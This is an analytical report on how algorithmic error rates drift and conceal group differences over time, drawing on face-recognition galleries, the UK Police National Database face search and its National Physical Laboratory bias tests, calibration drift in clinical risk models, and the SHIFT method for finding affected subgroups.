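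Few operators would expect this from the software's documentation. Developers often recommend a threshold based on trials with their own test populations. NIST points out that if people from a new group with a higher false positive rate are both enrolled and searched, false positives will be more common than expected at the recommended threshold.

These formulas do not apply to algorithms that adjust their scores to the gallery or search only part of it. Adding or removing one group could in principle change such an algorithm's results for another. Even if the overall FPIR stays flat as the gallery grows, it is an average and can hide differences between groups. NIST recommends testing these algorithms separately instead of predicting their behaviour from one-to-one results.

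### A gallery that nobody refreshes

The mix of template ages in a gallery also changes over time. If nobody joins, leaves or re-enrols, the average time since enrolment rises by one year every year. If the gallery starts empty and adds the same number of people each year without removing anyone, the average rises half as fast, reaching about five years after ten years. If new enrolments replace a random fraction *r* of the entries each year, the average levels off at (1 − *r*)/*r* years, which is nine years for 10% turnover and four years for 20%.

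The effect on misses depends on who is in the gallery. In Grother's results for the algorithm trueface_000, the miss rate with a threshold rises between 10 and 15 years after enrolment from 4.9% to 7.7% for men who enrolled at ages 31 to 45, and from 48.7% to 56.5% for boys who enrolled at ages 13 to 15. If an agency enrolled everyone in a single year, and 95% of its searches were for these men and 5% for these boys, its overall miss rate would rise from 7.1% to 10.1% over the same period. A group's share of all misses is a poor substitute for its own miss rate. In this example, the boys' share would fall from 34% to 28% even as their miss rate rose, because the men's rate grew faster in proportion.

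New members can hide the ageing of old templates. If 10,000 members who enrolled ten years ago have an FNMR of 3%, and 40,000 recent members have an FNMR of 0.5%, the average is 1%, assuming everyone travels equally often. The scheme can hold that average for years by recruiting quickly. When recruitment slows, the average climbs even though templates are ageing no faster than before, so an operator who looks for a recent fault will not find one.

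The average age of all templates in the gallery can differ from the average age of those that affect the miss rate. Someone who enrolled 15 years ago and has since moved abroad adds nothing to the miss rate, because nobody searches for them. But their entry remains in **g** and can still falsely match a stranger.

### When badly served people leave

So far the mix has changed for reasons unrelated to errors. But errors can themselves drive people away. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled this as a loop. If *λ*ₖ(*t*) is the expected number of users from group *k* in round *t*, then

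*λ*ₖ(*t* + 1) = *λ*ₖ(*t*) × *ν*(*R*ₖ) + *b*ₖ.

*R*ₖ is the group's average loss, such as its error rate, and *ν* is the fraction of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises. The last term, *b*ₖ, is the number of newcomers in each round.

If the model never changes, each group settles at *b*/(1 − *ν*) users. Suppose two groups each gain *b* = 1,000 users per round, have error rates of 2% and 10%, and lose a fraction of their users, 1 − *ν*, equal to their error rate. If they start at equal size, the average error rate is 6%. Eventually the first group has 50,000 users and the second has 10,000. The second group is then only a sixth of all users, and the average error rate has fallen to 3.3%.

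Neither group is served better than it was at the start, so the whole improvement comes from the changing mix of people. Counting failures by group would not reveal the problem either, because both groups settle at 1,000 failures a round. It is visible only in the groups' separate failure rates, 2% and 10%.

Hashimoto and colleagues focused mainly on what happens when a developer retrains the model on the users who remain. A smaller group then has less influence on the next model, receives worse service and shrinks further. In one of their examples, the right answer is −1 for one group and +1 for the other, and the model must give everybody the same number. With equal groups, it learns to answer 0, and the squared error is 1 for everyone. If the +1 group reaches 51%, the answer moves to 0.02, slightly closer to that group's right answer. With their retention function, *ν* = e^(−loss), the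 group's lead over an even split grows by about a tenth in the next round and keeps growing. A random fluctuation can therefore make an initially perfectly fair model unfair.

The same thing happened in a simulation with two groups of equal size. One straight dividing line classified both groups well, but the best line for either group alone was no better than guessing for the other. After about 300 rounds of retraining, one group's accuracy fell rapidly in most runs. A training method that gives more weight to the examples with the largest errors kept accuracy at about 80% throughout.

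Their test with people used an autocomplete system for typing tweets. They trained five language models in the ordinary way and five with the alternative method, using 366,361 tweets and varying the proportion that an earlier classifier had labelled as African-American English rather than Standard American English. Then 1,000 paid online workers each copied out ten tweets in one of the two dialects with the help of one model, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using such a system.

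For tweets in the minority dialect, the alternative method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share of people willing to continue from 70% to 85%. The difference in retention compounds over repeated rounds, so a group that constantly retains 70% of its members levels off at about 3.3 times the number of newcomers who join each round, compared with 6.7 times at 85%.

This experiment supports only one link in the loop, that worse suggestions make people less likely to say they would continue. No one left during the experiment, and the researchers simulated the later rounds from the survey answers because running the whole process online would have cost too much. They also assigned each worker a dialect, which the worker did not necessarily speak. Someone who deals every day with software that handles their own way of writing badly might react more strongly than a paid worker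 who copies ten tweets.

The model's assumptions matter as much as the survey. The model assumes that users decide independently, react only to their group's current average loss, and stay or leave according to the same function in every group. It also assumes that newcomers arrive at a constant rate, however bad the service's reputation, that users have no competing service to join, and that nobody has to stay.

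### How far the retention loop carries over

Later theory has relaxed some of these assumptions. In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), Zhang, Tekin and colleagues proved that once a group's share starts to fall, it keeps falling if the system is still growing from a balanced start and a larger share brings a group better decisions and higher retention. Common fairness rules, such as equal false positive rates, do not necessarily prevent this. A rule helps if it equalises whatever makes people leave. For example, equalising false match rates will not retain travellers who leave because of false rejections.

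The assumption about newcomers matters. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a simulation of a platform that began with 496 users from one group and 504 from another. People who received no recommendation left, and each newcomer's chance of belonging to a group equalled that group's current share. The second group ended with 8.9% of users. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes the same process. Constant arrivals keep a group's numbers above some minimum, but here a shrinking group also attracts fewer newcomers. If one group's retention stays lower, its share can fall towards zero even if nobody retrains the model.

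Competition between services can improve the outcome for users. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) shows that when several services retrain on their own users, the stable result is that each group gathers at one service, which learns to serve it well. This depends on users being able to choose a service, which travellers at an airport rarely can. A service that a group has abandoned would also still report better average performance.

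Retention can also make a short trial of new software misleading. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, modelled a platform that improves recommendations by 75% for its worst-served users and makes them about 6% worse for the rest. Average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, first rises from 0.625 to 0.637. But the well-served users slowly leave, more of the others stay, and the average settles at 0.611. The total number of users stays above its old level until the seventh period, so a one-period trial would look successful. The model is not based on field data, and Ma chose its numbers to illustrate the effect. The problem is real, though, because a trial tests new software on the users whom the old software retained.

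There is much less field evidence, and some of it points the other way. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) studied discrimination against minority drivers on an online platform and checked in December 2018 which drivers had stopped receiving reviews. Among established drivers, the odds of having left were about 12% lower for minority drivers than for others. New minority drivers were no more likely to leave than other new drivers. The study is only an indirect test because it concerns discrimination rather than model errors. But it shows that worse treatment does not always make people more likely to leave, perhaps because their alternatives are even worse.

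The fixed-model version of the loop usually applies to biometric systems, since customers rarely retrain recognition software on their own users. A voluntary traveller scheme may lose the members it rejects most often and then report a lower false non-match rate (FNMR), but the software doesn't get worse for those who stay because others left. People cannot opt out of a police or immigration gallery, so there is no reason to expect the loop there.

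### People who never enrol

Some people are missing from the statistics from the start. If a scanner cannot make a usable template from someone's worn fingerprints, that person never makes a recorded attempt, so the average error rate leaves them out even though the system fails them every time.

The failure-to-enrol rate is the share of people for whom the system cannot create a template. Combining it with the FNMR gives the chance that an applicant fails either to enrol or to match at a given attempt:

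total failure = 1 − (1 − failure-to-enrol rate) × (1 − FNMR).

Suppose 1,000 people over 75 apply to a fingerprint scheme and 80 of them cannot enrol. If the other 920 have a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 4%, the scheme will report 4%, but the total failure rate, including those who could not enrol, is 11.7%. If the agency running the scheme then demanded clearer prints, turning away 150 applicants instead of 80, and the FNMR among the rest fell to 2%, the reported error rate would halve while the total failure rate rose to 16.7%.

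As the population ages, more members are excluded this way. A member who enrolled at 60 may be unable to give a usable print at a renewal 20 years later. Once the agency removes the old template, that person's rejections no longer count toward the FNMR, so the average for members over 75 improves.

In a search system, the omission can look like a success. If an applicant has no usable template under an earlier name, a search for duplicates will return nobody. The operator then counts the applicant as someone outside the gallery, for whom an empty result is correct. To count such cases, the agency has to record every failed enrolment, with the person's age and any other characteristics it uses to define groups.

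## The UK Police National Database, a face search in use since 2014

For more than a decade, British police have been able to search by face through a national gallery of custody photographs. Tests of the version they now use found far more false positives for Black and Asian people than for white people, more for women than for men, and more for people under 42 than for older people. The size of these gaps became public only in December 2025.

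The Police National Database opened in 2011 to let forces share intelligence. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests dates the database's face search to 2013, while Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, that forces have had it since 2014. An officer submits a probe image, often a still from CCTV or a phone, and Cognitec's software compares it with about 19 million pictures of people the police have detained. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month.

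### Early warnings

In 2017 the biometrics commissioner, Paul Wiles, warned that the uneven quality of custody photographs could lead to "false intelligence or wrongful allegations", according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*.

The search algorithm was updated in 2021. In tests the next year, the Home Office found that the system returned seven times as many correct matches as before. It also found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups. Wilding and Boffey report that earlier versions had similar problems, so the update improved average performance without removing the gaps.

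The Home Office then commissioned an independent test from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. In March 2024, the department received draft findings showing a potential bias, according to *Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026). Police chiefs learned of the findings in September and ministers in October.

### The laboratory's test

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test with 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets. The photographs included custody-style portraits, smartphone and camera pictures, and selfies. One portrait of each volunteer went into a gallery with about 180,000 real custody images from the Metropolitan Police. The real images were split evenly among Asian, Black and white men and women, with about 30,000 in each of the six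 groups.

The laboratory ran 3,513 "mated" searches, in which the gallery held another picture of the volunteer, and 3,914 "non-mated" searches, in which it did not. Without a threshold, the right person ranked first in 3,510 of the mated searches, or 99.91%.

The pictures were much easier to match than many that police use. Faces were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. All the volunteers' pictures came from a dataset collected in 2022, so the test involved almost no template ageing. The 99.91% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a search with a blurred CCTV image will find someone whose custody photograph is ten years old.

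### Why the headline figure hid the differences

The 99.91% figure covers only searches for people who were in the gallery, so it leaves out every search that counts towards the FPIR. There were also only three failures, too few to reveal much about differences in misses between groups. One white woman and one Black woman were ranked second, and the software could not process one picture of a Black man.

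Without a threshold the FPIR is 100% for every group, so the differences appear only when the software applies one.

| Threshold | TPIR, everyone | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, white | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
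| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The average FPIR for Black people combines very different rates for women and men. At 0.80, the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Among Asian people, men had the higher rate, 5.3% against 3.0% for women, but that difference could be due to chance.

The white rate of 0.04% probably comes from a single false positive, since the white volunteers supplied only about 1,600 searches. The widely reported finding that Black women had almost 100 times as many false positives as white women is therefore very imprecise. At 0.75, where both groups had more errors, the ratio was about 12. The laboratory's tests still leave little doubt that the gap is real.

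The FPIR at 0.80 also varied by age. It was 3.3% for people aged 12 to 20, 5.2% for ages 21 to 29, 2.2% for ages 30 to 41, and 0.1% for ages 42 to 76. Only the difference between the oldest band and the younger ones was statistically significant. The differences in misses between age bands were small enough that they could be due to chance. These results don't support Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, which lists older people among the groups with higher error rates.

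This pattern differs from NIST's results, in which the elderly usually had more false positives than the middle-aged. The gallery may explain part of the difference, because only a quarter of its custody pictures showed people over 40, and their ages spanned more than 30 years. An older volunteer therefore had fewer strangers of a similar age to match. People in their twenties had roughly four times as many gallery images per year of age as people over 40, which could explain a fourfold gap in false positives but is unlikely to explain a fiftyfold one.

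The laboratory tested one version of the software on pictures from one period. Its results reveal a failure that stayed hidden in a long deployment, but they do not show that the failure grew. That would require comparable tests from two or more dates. The Home Office's 2022 findings suggest that the gaps had existed for years, but Wilding and Boffey's account of those findings gives no group rates to compare with the laboratory's later ones.

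### From the test gallery to the real one

The laboratory also recalculated its results for different mixes of searches. At a threshold of 0.70, 34% of non-mated searches returned at least one candidate when each combination of sex and ethnicity made up an equal share of the searches. When the laboratory weighted the searches to match police arrests, the figure fell to 13%, mainly because white men, who had the lowest FPIR, accounted for 69% of arrests. The rate for Black women was still 71.6%, and they made up 1% of the arrests but 9% of the false top candidates.

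The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched can affect the candidate lists more than bias in the algorithm does. That is true of each group's share of the lists, but a Black woman whose picture is in the gallery cares more about her own chance of appearing on a list.

The recalculation kept the gallery evenly balanced, but the real one almost certainly isn't. If the 19 million pictures had the same mix as the arrests, about 190,000 would show Black women, roughly six times as many as in the test, and about 2.5 million would show white women, 84 times as many. If comparisons are independent and false matches occur only within the same sex and ethnic group, these larger numbers would raise the FPIR at a threshold of 0.80 from 9.9% to about 49% for Black women, and from 0.1% to about 8% for white women.

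These are rough estimates, especially the second, because the original 0.1% is very uncertain. They also assume that the pictures are as good as the volunteers'. On these assumptions, both groups would have many more false positives than in the test, but the ratio between them would fall from about 100 to about 6.

### One month at a higher threshold

After the briefing in September 2024, the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policing across forces, ordered a higher threshold. The council reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to council documents seen by Wilding and Boffey, the higher threshold greatly reduced bias by race, age and sex. It also cut the share of searches that produced potential matches from 56% to 14%.

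Police argue that a search exists to generate leads, and that an officer can discard a bad one. A missed match may leave a violent offender unidentified. Jones told Parliament in March 2026 that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces, balancing fairness between groups against the need to find true matches.

The laboratory's results give this argument some support. At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false positives, but it missed 17% of the Black men who were in the gallery and only 1% of the Asian men. A stricter threshold can therefore replace one difference between groups with another, although missed matches and false accusations harm different people.

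Critics answer that the system puts innocent people at risk for the sake of convenience. A false positive can make an innocent enrolled person a suspect, and the risk is higher in some groups than in others. Pete Fussey, who once independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak reason to override fundamental rights. He added that false leads waste police time.

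The fall from 56% to 14% does not settle the argument, because these are the shares of searches that returned potential matches, whether or not the matches were correct. Suppose the higher threshold was 0.90 and real searches behaved like those in the test, so that the software still found 92% of the people it should have found. At most 14% of searches could have found the right person at the higher threshold, so at most about 15% could have done so at the lower one. Correct matches would then account for at most about 1 of the 42 percentage points lost.

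Poor pictures could reverse that conclusion. If only a third of correct matches scored above the higher threshold, correct matches could account for up to 28 of the 42 points. Forces would have to follow up a sample of the leads that the higher threshold removed to find out how many were correct.

The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that almost 98% of searches produced no match or intelligence lead. That figure may reflect results after officers had reviewed the candidates, so it isn't directly comparable with the 56%.

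The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold they now use, but the Home Office says the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the gallery. In the laboratory's test, the rate was 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80. If the Home Office's figure comes from that test, the operational threshold is probably about 0.80 or lower, where the group differences are large.

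### What human review can catch

Both sides' arguments depend partly on how well people check the results. A trained user looks at the candidates first, and an investigating officer then reviews any apparent match. Police must treat the match as intelligence, not evidence, and look for corroboration before they act. The Home Office presents these steps as the main protection against the algorithm's bias.

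Reviewers remove some false candidates, but the laboratory did not test how many. Their task is harder than comparing two random strangers, because the software has picked the most similar faces from millions. If reviewers wrongly accept the same fraction of false candidates in every group, a group with ten times as many false candidates will still have ten times as many mistaken leads.

By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to the council's documents. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners said the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design", DIGIT reported. Nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a false match. When asked in January 2026 whether anyone had estimated the number of misidentifications, Jones gave no figure.

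### Publication and the replacement

The Home Office published the results on 4 December 2025, about 20 months after it received the draft. It said that "in a limited set of circumstances" the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include some groups. That wording understates differences that affected women, most younger people and two large ethnic groups.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had learned of the problem only the week before. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO's deputy commissioner called the delay disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

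The version tested, 5.5, was also out of date; the current version is 5.9. Cognitec told Biometric Update that later upgrades had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. The company has an obvious interest in making that claim, and the laboratory's results apply only to version 5.5.

The government has chosen a different supplier, Idemia, for a new national system. The National Physical Laboratory tested Idemia's algorithm in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of this test, the algorithm can search accurately at settings where performance does not vary significantly between groups. The methods and images were similar but not identical to those in the Cognitec test.

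Some accounts overstate this result. Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias cooperation on governance* reports that the laboratory found no differences between groups, and the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) calls the algorithm "without bias". A difference that is not statistically significant can still be real. At 0.85, the old Cognitec software also had no significant differences in FPIR, although the rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white people.

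Small tests make this problem worse. The Cognitec test included 60 Black women, who supplied about 590 non-mated searches. If an algorithm's true FPIR for them were 0.1%, more than half of tests that size would find no false positives, even if every search were independent. That rate could still produce many errors in a gallery of millions.

The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* reports that an earlier test of another supplier's algorithm, NEC's, found no demographic variation in searches of this type. If that finding, like Cognitec's 99.91%, came from mated searches without a threshold, it provides little information about false positives.

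The Home Office had expected the replacement to become operational in 2026, but on 4 November it announced that forces would be able to roll it out "from next year". The department also promised a law requiring independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. A new watchdog would be able to seek court injunctions against forces that break the rules.

### The inspectorate's findings

The government asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services to examine how police use these searches and whether they had led to wrongful arrests. CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, summarises the inspectorate's November 2026 report in *Facial recognition technology* (2026). Police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match.

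That share is higher than the 56% recorded before the threshold rose in 2024, but the difference is not good evidence that the software's errors increased. The two figures may cover different systems, thresholds and mixes of pictures, and neither separates correct candidates from false ones.

Inspectors found that some officers had relied too heavily on potential matches without making enough other checks, according to CaraComp. This weakens the claim that human review reliably catches the algorithm's errors, though "some" doesn't indicate how often the checks failed. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly.

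Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, exposing people to false matches when they should no longer have been in the gallery. Records were poor too, and someone could become a suspect without any note of the search that led to them. Without a record of each search and its outcome, forces cannot calculate how often false matches led them to the wrong person, or whether that happened more often in some groups. The ICO had also found weaknesses when it audited five forces, with lower compliance for retrospective searches than for live face recognition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

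## Slow drift in clinical risk models and chatbots

A hospital model that predicts patient outcomes can stay fixed for years while its patients grow older and their treatment changes. It then tends to fail in much the same way as old face templates of teenagers, because its scores no longer suit the threshold even though they still rank people in roughly the right order.

### Predicted and observed risk

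A clinical risk model turns facts about a patient into a probability, such as a 10% chance of dying after an operation. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) defines calibration as the agreement between such estimates and the observed proportions of events. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten patients with a predicted risk of 10% will die.

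Discrimination is a model's ability to tell higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. Researchers usually measure it with the c-statistic, also called the AUC, which is the chance that a random patient who had the event received a higher predicted risk than a random patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A model can lose calibration but keep its discrimination, because doubling every predicted risk, for example, would leave the order of the patients unchanged.

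This happened to EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues cite its results for 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011.

| | Average predicted risk | Observed deaths | Observed divided by predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the period | 5.6% | 4.1% | 0.73 |
| End of the period | 7.6% | 2.8% | 0.37 |

The model's c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline, but predicted risk rose while deaths fell. Predicted risk rose because patients were older by the end and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Meanwhile, surgery, anaesthesia and aftercare improved, which may also have made surgeons more willing to operate on such patients.

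At the end of the period, a hospital with a death rate of 2.8% had only average results, but by EuroSCORE it would have appeared to prevent 63% of the expected deaths. Overestimated risks can also lead to unnecessary treatment. If doctors recommend a biopsy whenever the predicted risk of a serious cancer reaches 10%, and the model doubles every risk, they will recommend biopsies for patients whose true risk is 5%.

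### Nine years of kidney-injury predictions

*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017) is an early study of this problem by Davis, Lasko and colleagues. They used 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals to build seven models, of several kinds, to predict which patients would develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, while in hospital. They then tested the unchanged models on admissions in each of the next nine years.

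The c-statistics stayed at roughly 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk. According to Van Calster and colleagues, the share of patients who developed the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, even though patients were getting older and more had a history of diabetes or cancer.

The overestimate grew over time in the regression models, which combine weighted risk factors in a formula. It stayed small and stable in the random forest, which averages many decision trees, and in the neural network. Davis's 2017 thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, also examined models that predict death within 30 days of admission. Among these, a regression that penalized large weights drifted about as little as the random forest, so the use of regression does not fully explain the drift.

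More recent data also show a model's calibration worsening while its ranking barely changes. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* tested a model of severe tooth loss that its developers had frozen in 2016. By 2024 its AUC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but the ratio of observed to expected cases had fallen from 1.01 to 0.79, meaning the model predicted too many cases. On a different US health survey the ratio was 1.35, meaning it predicted too few. A change in how researchers collect the data can thus affect calibration more than eight years of drift.

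*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of Polish intensive-care patients from 2010 to 2020, distinguishes two kinds of calibration drift. In level drift, all the predicted risks are too high or too low, but the relative weights of the risk factors are still right. In structural drift, the weights are wrong. After adjustment for the other factors, 15 of the 37 risk factors had significantly different associations with death in different periods, but the fitted model showed only level drift because the changes partly cancelled out.

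That is reassuring for the average patient, but the changes may not cancel within a group. If a model now gives too much weight to kidney disease and too little to frailty, its average prediction can be correct, but it will still underestimate the risk for frail patients with healthy kidneys.

### A national risk score with a steady average

The VA gives millions of veterans a Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score, which ranks them by their risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. The VA trained version 2.5 of the model on 2016 records and deployed it in January 2019. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the original formula to about 5.5 million veterans a year from 2016 to 2020. The results for 2016 to 2018 show how the model would have performed before the VA began to use it.

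The table shows the results when the score flags the top tenth of veterans as high-risk.

| | 2016 scores | 2020 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans who went into hospital or died within 90 days | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Share of those veterans whom the score had flagged | 48% | 48% |
| Share of flagged veterans who went into hospital or died | 18% | 14% |
| Overall accuracy | 89.9% | 89.9% |

Accuracy was the same in both years, although a larger share of the flags were false alarms. Accuracy is a poor measure for rare events, since a model that flagged nobody would have been 97% accurate in 2020.

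Kolla and colleagues describe the extra false alarms as a decline in performance. Judging by the table, nearly all of that decline came from the drop in hospital stays and deaths, and very little from worse ranking. The score is a percentile, so it flags about a tenth of veterans however many of them fall ill. When fewer do, more of those flags must be false alarms. If the model had caught the same share of cases in 2020 as in 2016, the share of correct flags would still have fallen from 18.2% to 14.4%. The decline was also no smaller when the researchers removed the inputs that had changed most and retrained the model, which fits this explanation.

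The study found no significant change between 2016 and 2018. Most of the drift came with the pandemic, when many people stayed away from hospitals, which shows that a clinical model does not always decay steadily.

The false alarms affected a quality-of-care measure that the VA tracks, the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit. That share barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020, but false alarms rose from 61% to 69% of the high-risk veterans who received a visit.

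Kolla and colleagues did not report errors by race or sex, so the rate could have fallen in a small group even though it held steady at 48% overall. Women, for example, made up only 8.0% of the veterans in 2016 and 9.6% in 2020.

### Results by race and sex

Most fairness audits examine a model at one point in time, as *KAISEN* (2026) points out. One such audit, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group. A result like this may not hold five years later.

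In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used data from 1.74 million operations at VA hospitals. They trained three random forests on cases from 2013 to predict death, pneumonia and unplanned readmission within 30 days of surgery, then measured performance across groups every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They based their design on a widely used surgical risk calculator, but no hospital had used these particular models on patients.

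The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and white patients, but faster for Black patients. In the 2013 test, the model had been 1.3 percentage points more accurate for Black patients, so the faster fall would first have closed that gap and then reversed it. The accuracy gap between women and men also grew in all three models.

The models were more accurate for women at the start, but they did not necessarily serve women better. In the 2013 test, the pneumonia model's accuracy was 9 percentage points higher for women than for men, but the share of eventual pneumonia cases it caught was 18 points lower for women (95% CI 1 to 34). Only about 2% of patients develop pneumonia, so accuracy depends almost entirely on how often the model is right about the patients who don't. A model that flags few women will therefore have high accuracy for women even if it misses many of those who fall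 ill.

The pneumonia model's calibration, by contrast, got worse for men and stayed about the same for women, so the gap between them narrowed. Recalibrating the model for the whole population helped both sexes, but it helped men more, and the gap was wider than without recalibration. The model that wasn't recalibrated therefore looked fairer by this measure, although it served neither sex better. As with the summary measures for face recognition, reports of a gap need to include both groups' error rates.

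The mix of patients also changed, with women's share of operations rising from 7.6% to 11.5%. An average quarter still had only about 3,700 operations on women, which would mean about 37 deaths at the overall death rate of 1%. The true number was lower, since women died less often than men. One quarter's figures for women are therefore weak evidence of changes in the mortality model. The ten-year trends are stronger evidence, though Davis and colleagues ran many tests without correcting for multiple testing and call the study exploratory.

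### Finding the group and the cause

Davis and colleagues chose race and sex in advance, so they could not have found a failure confined to, say, diabetic patients who live alone. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method that searches for the affected group by comparing old data with new data in two stages.

First, the analyst chooses the smallest group worth worrying about and the largest acceptable increase in errors, called the tolerance. The method then splits any group's increase into two parts. If *A* is the group, 0 marks the old data and 1 the new data, then

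change in loss = (E₁[*Z*₀ | *A*] − E₀[*Z*₀ | *A*]) + E₁[*Z*₁ − *Z*₀ | *A*].

*Z*₀ is the model's expected loss for a person with given characteristics under the old relation between characteristics and outcomes, and *Z*₁ is the expected loss under the new relation. The loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The first part of the sum is the effect of covariate shift, a change in the mix of people within the group. The second is the effect of outcome shift, also called concept drift.

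Suppose a readmission model is wrong about 5% of its patients over 75 who live with family and 20% of those who live alone. The share of over-75s living alone rises from 20% to 50%, which raises the group's overall error rate from 8% to 12.5%. The hospital then ends its home visits, and the error rate for those who live alone rises to 34%, bringing the overall rate to 19.5%. The covariate shift in living arrangements added 4.5 points, and the outcome shift after the visits ended added 7. Only the outcome shift exceeds a tolerance of 5 points.

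The first stage tests whether either kind of shift has reduced performance by more than the tolerance in any sufficiently large group. A search through thousands of possible groups would always find one that looked bad by chance, so SHIFT splits the data in two. It uses one part to learn a rule that selects people whose errors seem to have risen most, and the other part to test whether errors really rose among the people the rule selects there.

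If the first stage finds harmed groups, the second stage looks for the variables responsible. For each candidate variable, or set of variables, SHIFT works out what would have happened if only that variable had shifted. It then tests whether this leaves an increase larger than the tolerance unexplained in any group. If the test finds no such increase, the variable is kept as a possible explanation. Because variables are kept unless the data rule them out, a small dataset tends to leave too many possible explanations. In the first stage, a small dataset tends to miss groups that have been harmed.

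Singh and colleagues' simulations give a sense of how much data SHIFT needs. With 8,000 old and 8,000 new records, and a shift that affected only one group, SHIFT detected the harm in 94% of trials with a covariate shift but only 56% of trials with an outcome shift. The better of two existing tests detected it in 46% and 26%, respectively.

### SHIFT on real data

Singh and colleagues tested SHIFT on two real problems, both comparing places rather than dates. In the first, they trained a neural network on Nebraska census data to predict who had public health insurance, then applied it to Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points on average and by 19.4 points in a group that made up 50.6% of the Louisiana records. SHIFT identified demographic variables as a possible explanation.

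The researchers then compared several repairs. One used all the variables to retrain the model for everyone. The targeted repair changed the model only for the affected group and only through the demographic variables. The table gives AUCs multiplied by 100.

| Model | Everyone | Group with large losses under the original model | Group with large losses after full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2 | 59.0 | |
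| Retrained for everyone | 73.0 | 67.3 | 41.8 |
| Targeted repair | 74.8 | 67.7 | 66.4 |

The two repairs worked about equally well for the group that the original model had served badly, but the targeted repair did less damage to other groups. Full retraining left one group with an AUC below 50, which is worse than guessing. That comparison is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals for the last column overlap, running from 24.6 to 59.2 and from 46.8 to 83.6. It is also biased towards the targeted repair, because the researchers picked the group for its poor results under full retraining and did not report a group picked for poor results under the targeted repair.

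The second problem involved a readmission model moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats many patients who cannot pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall and by 15.4 points in a group containing 41.8% of the new hospital's patients. If that group was equally common at both hospitals, its decline would account for the entire overall drop.

SHIFT identified the number of emergency department visits as the most likely cause of both kinds of shift. The researchers then found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected this data error, which retraining the model would have treated as a change in the patients, the covariate shift no longer caused a significant loss in any group.

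SHIFT does not require a diagram of which variables cause which, as some earlier methods do. It does need recorded outcomes in both datasets, and its explanations can include only recorded variables. Its statistical guarantees apply to large samples and depend on accurate estimates of the errors and of how the mix of people changed. They also assume that records are independent, which is harder to defend when the same hospital's patients appear in both the old and new data, as many would in a study of slow drift. Both affected groups in the two studies were large, so the results do not show how well SHIFT would find a group that makes up 5% of patients.

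### Who uses ChatGPT, and for what

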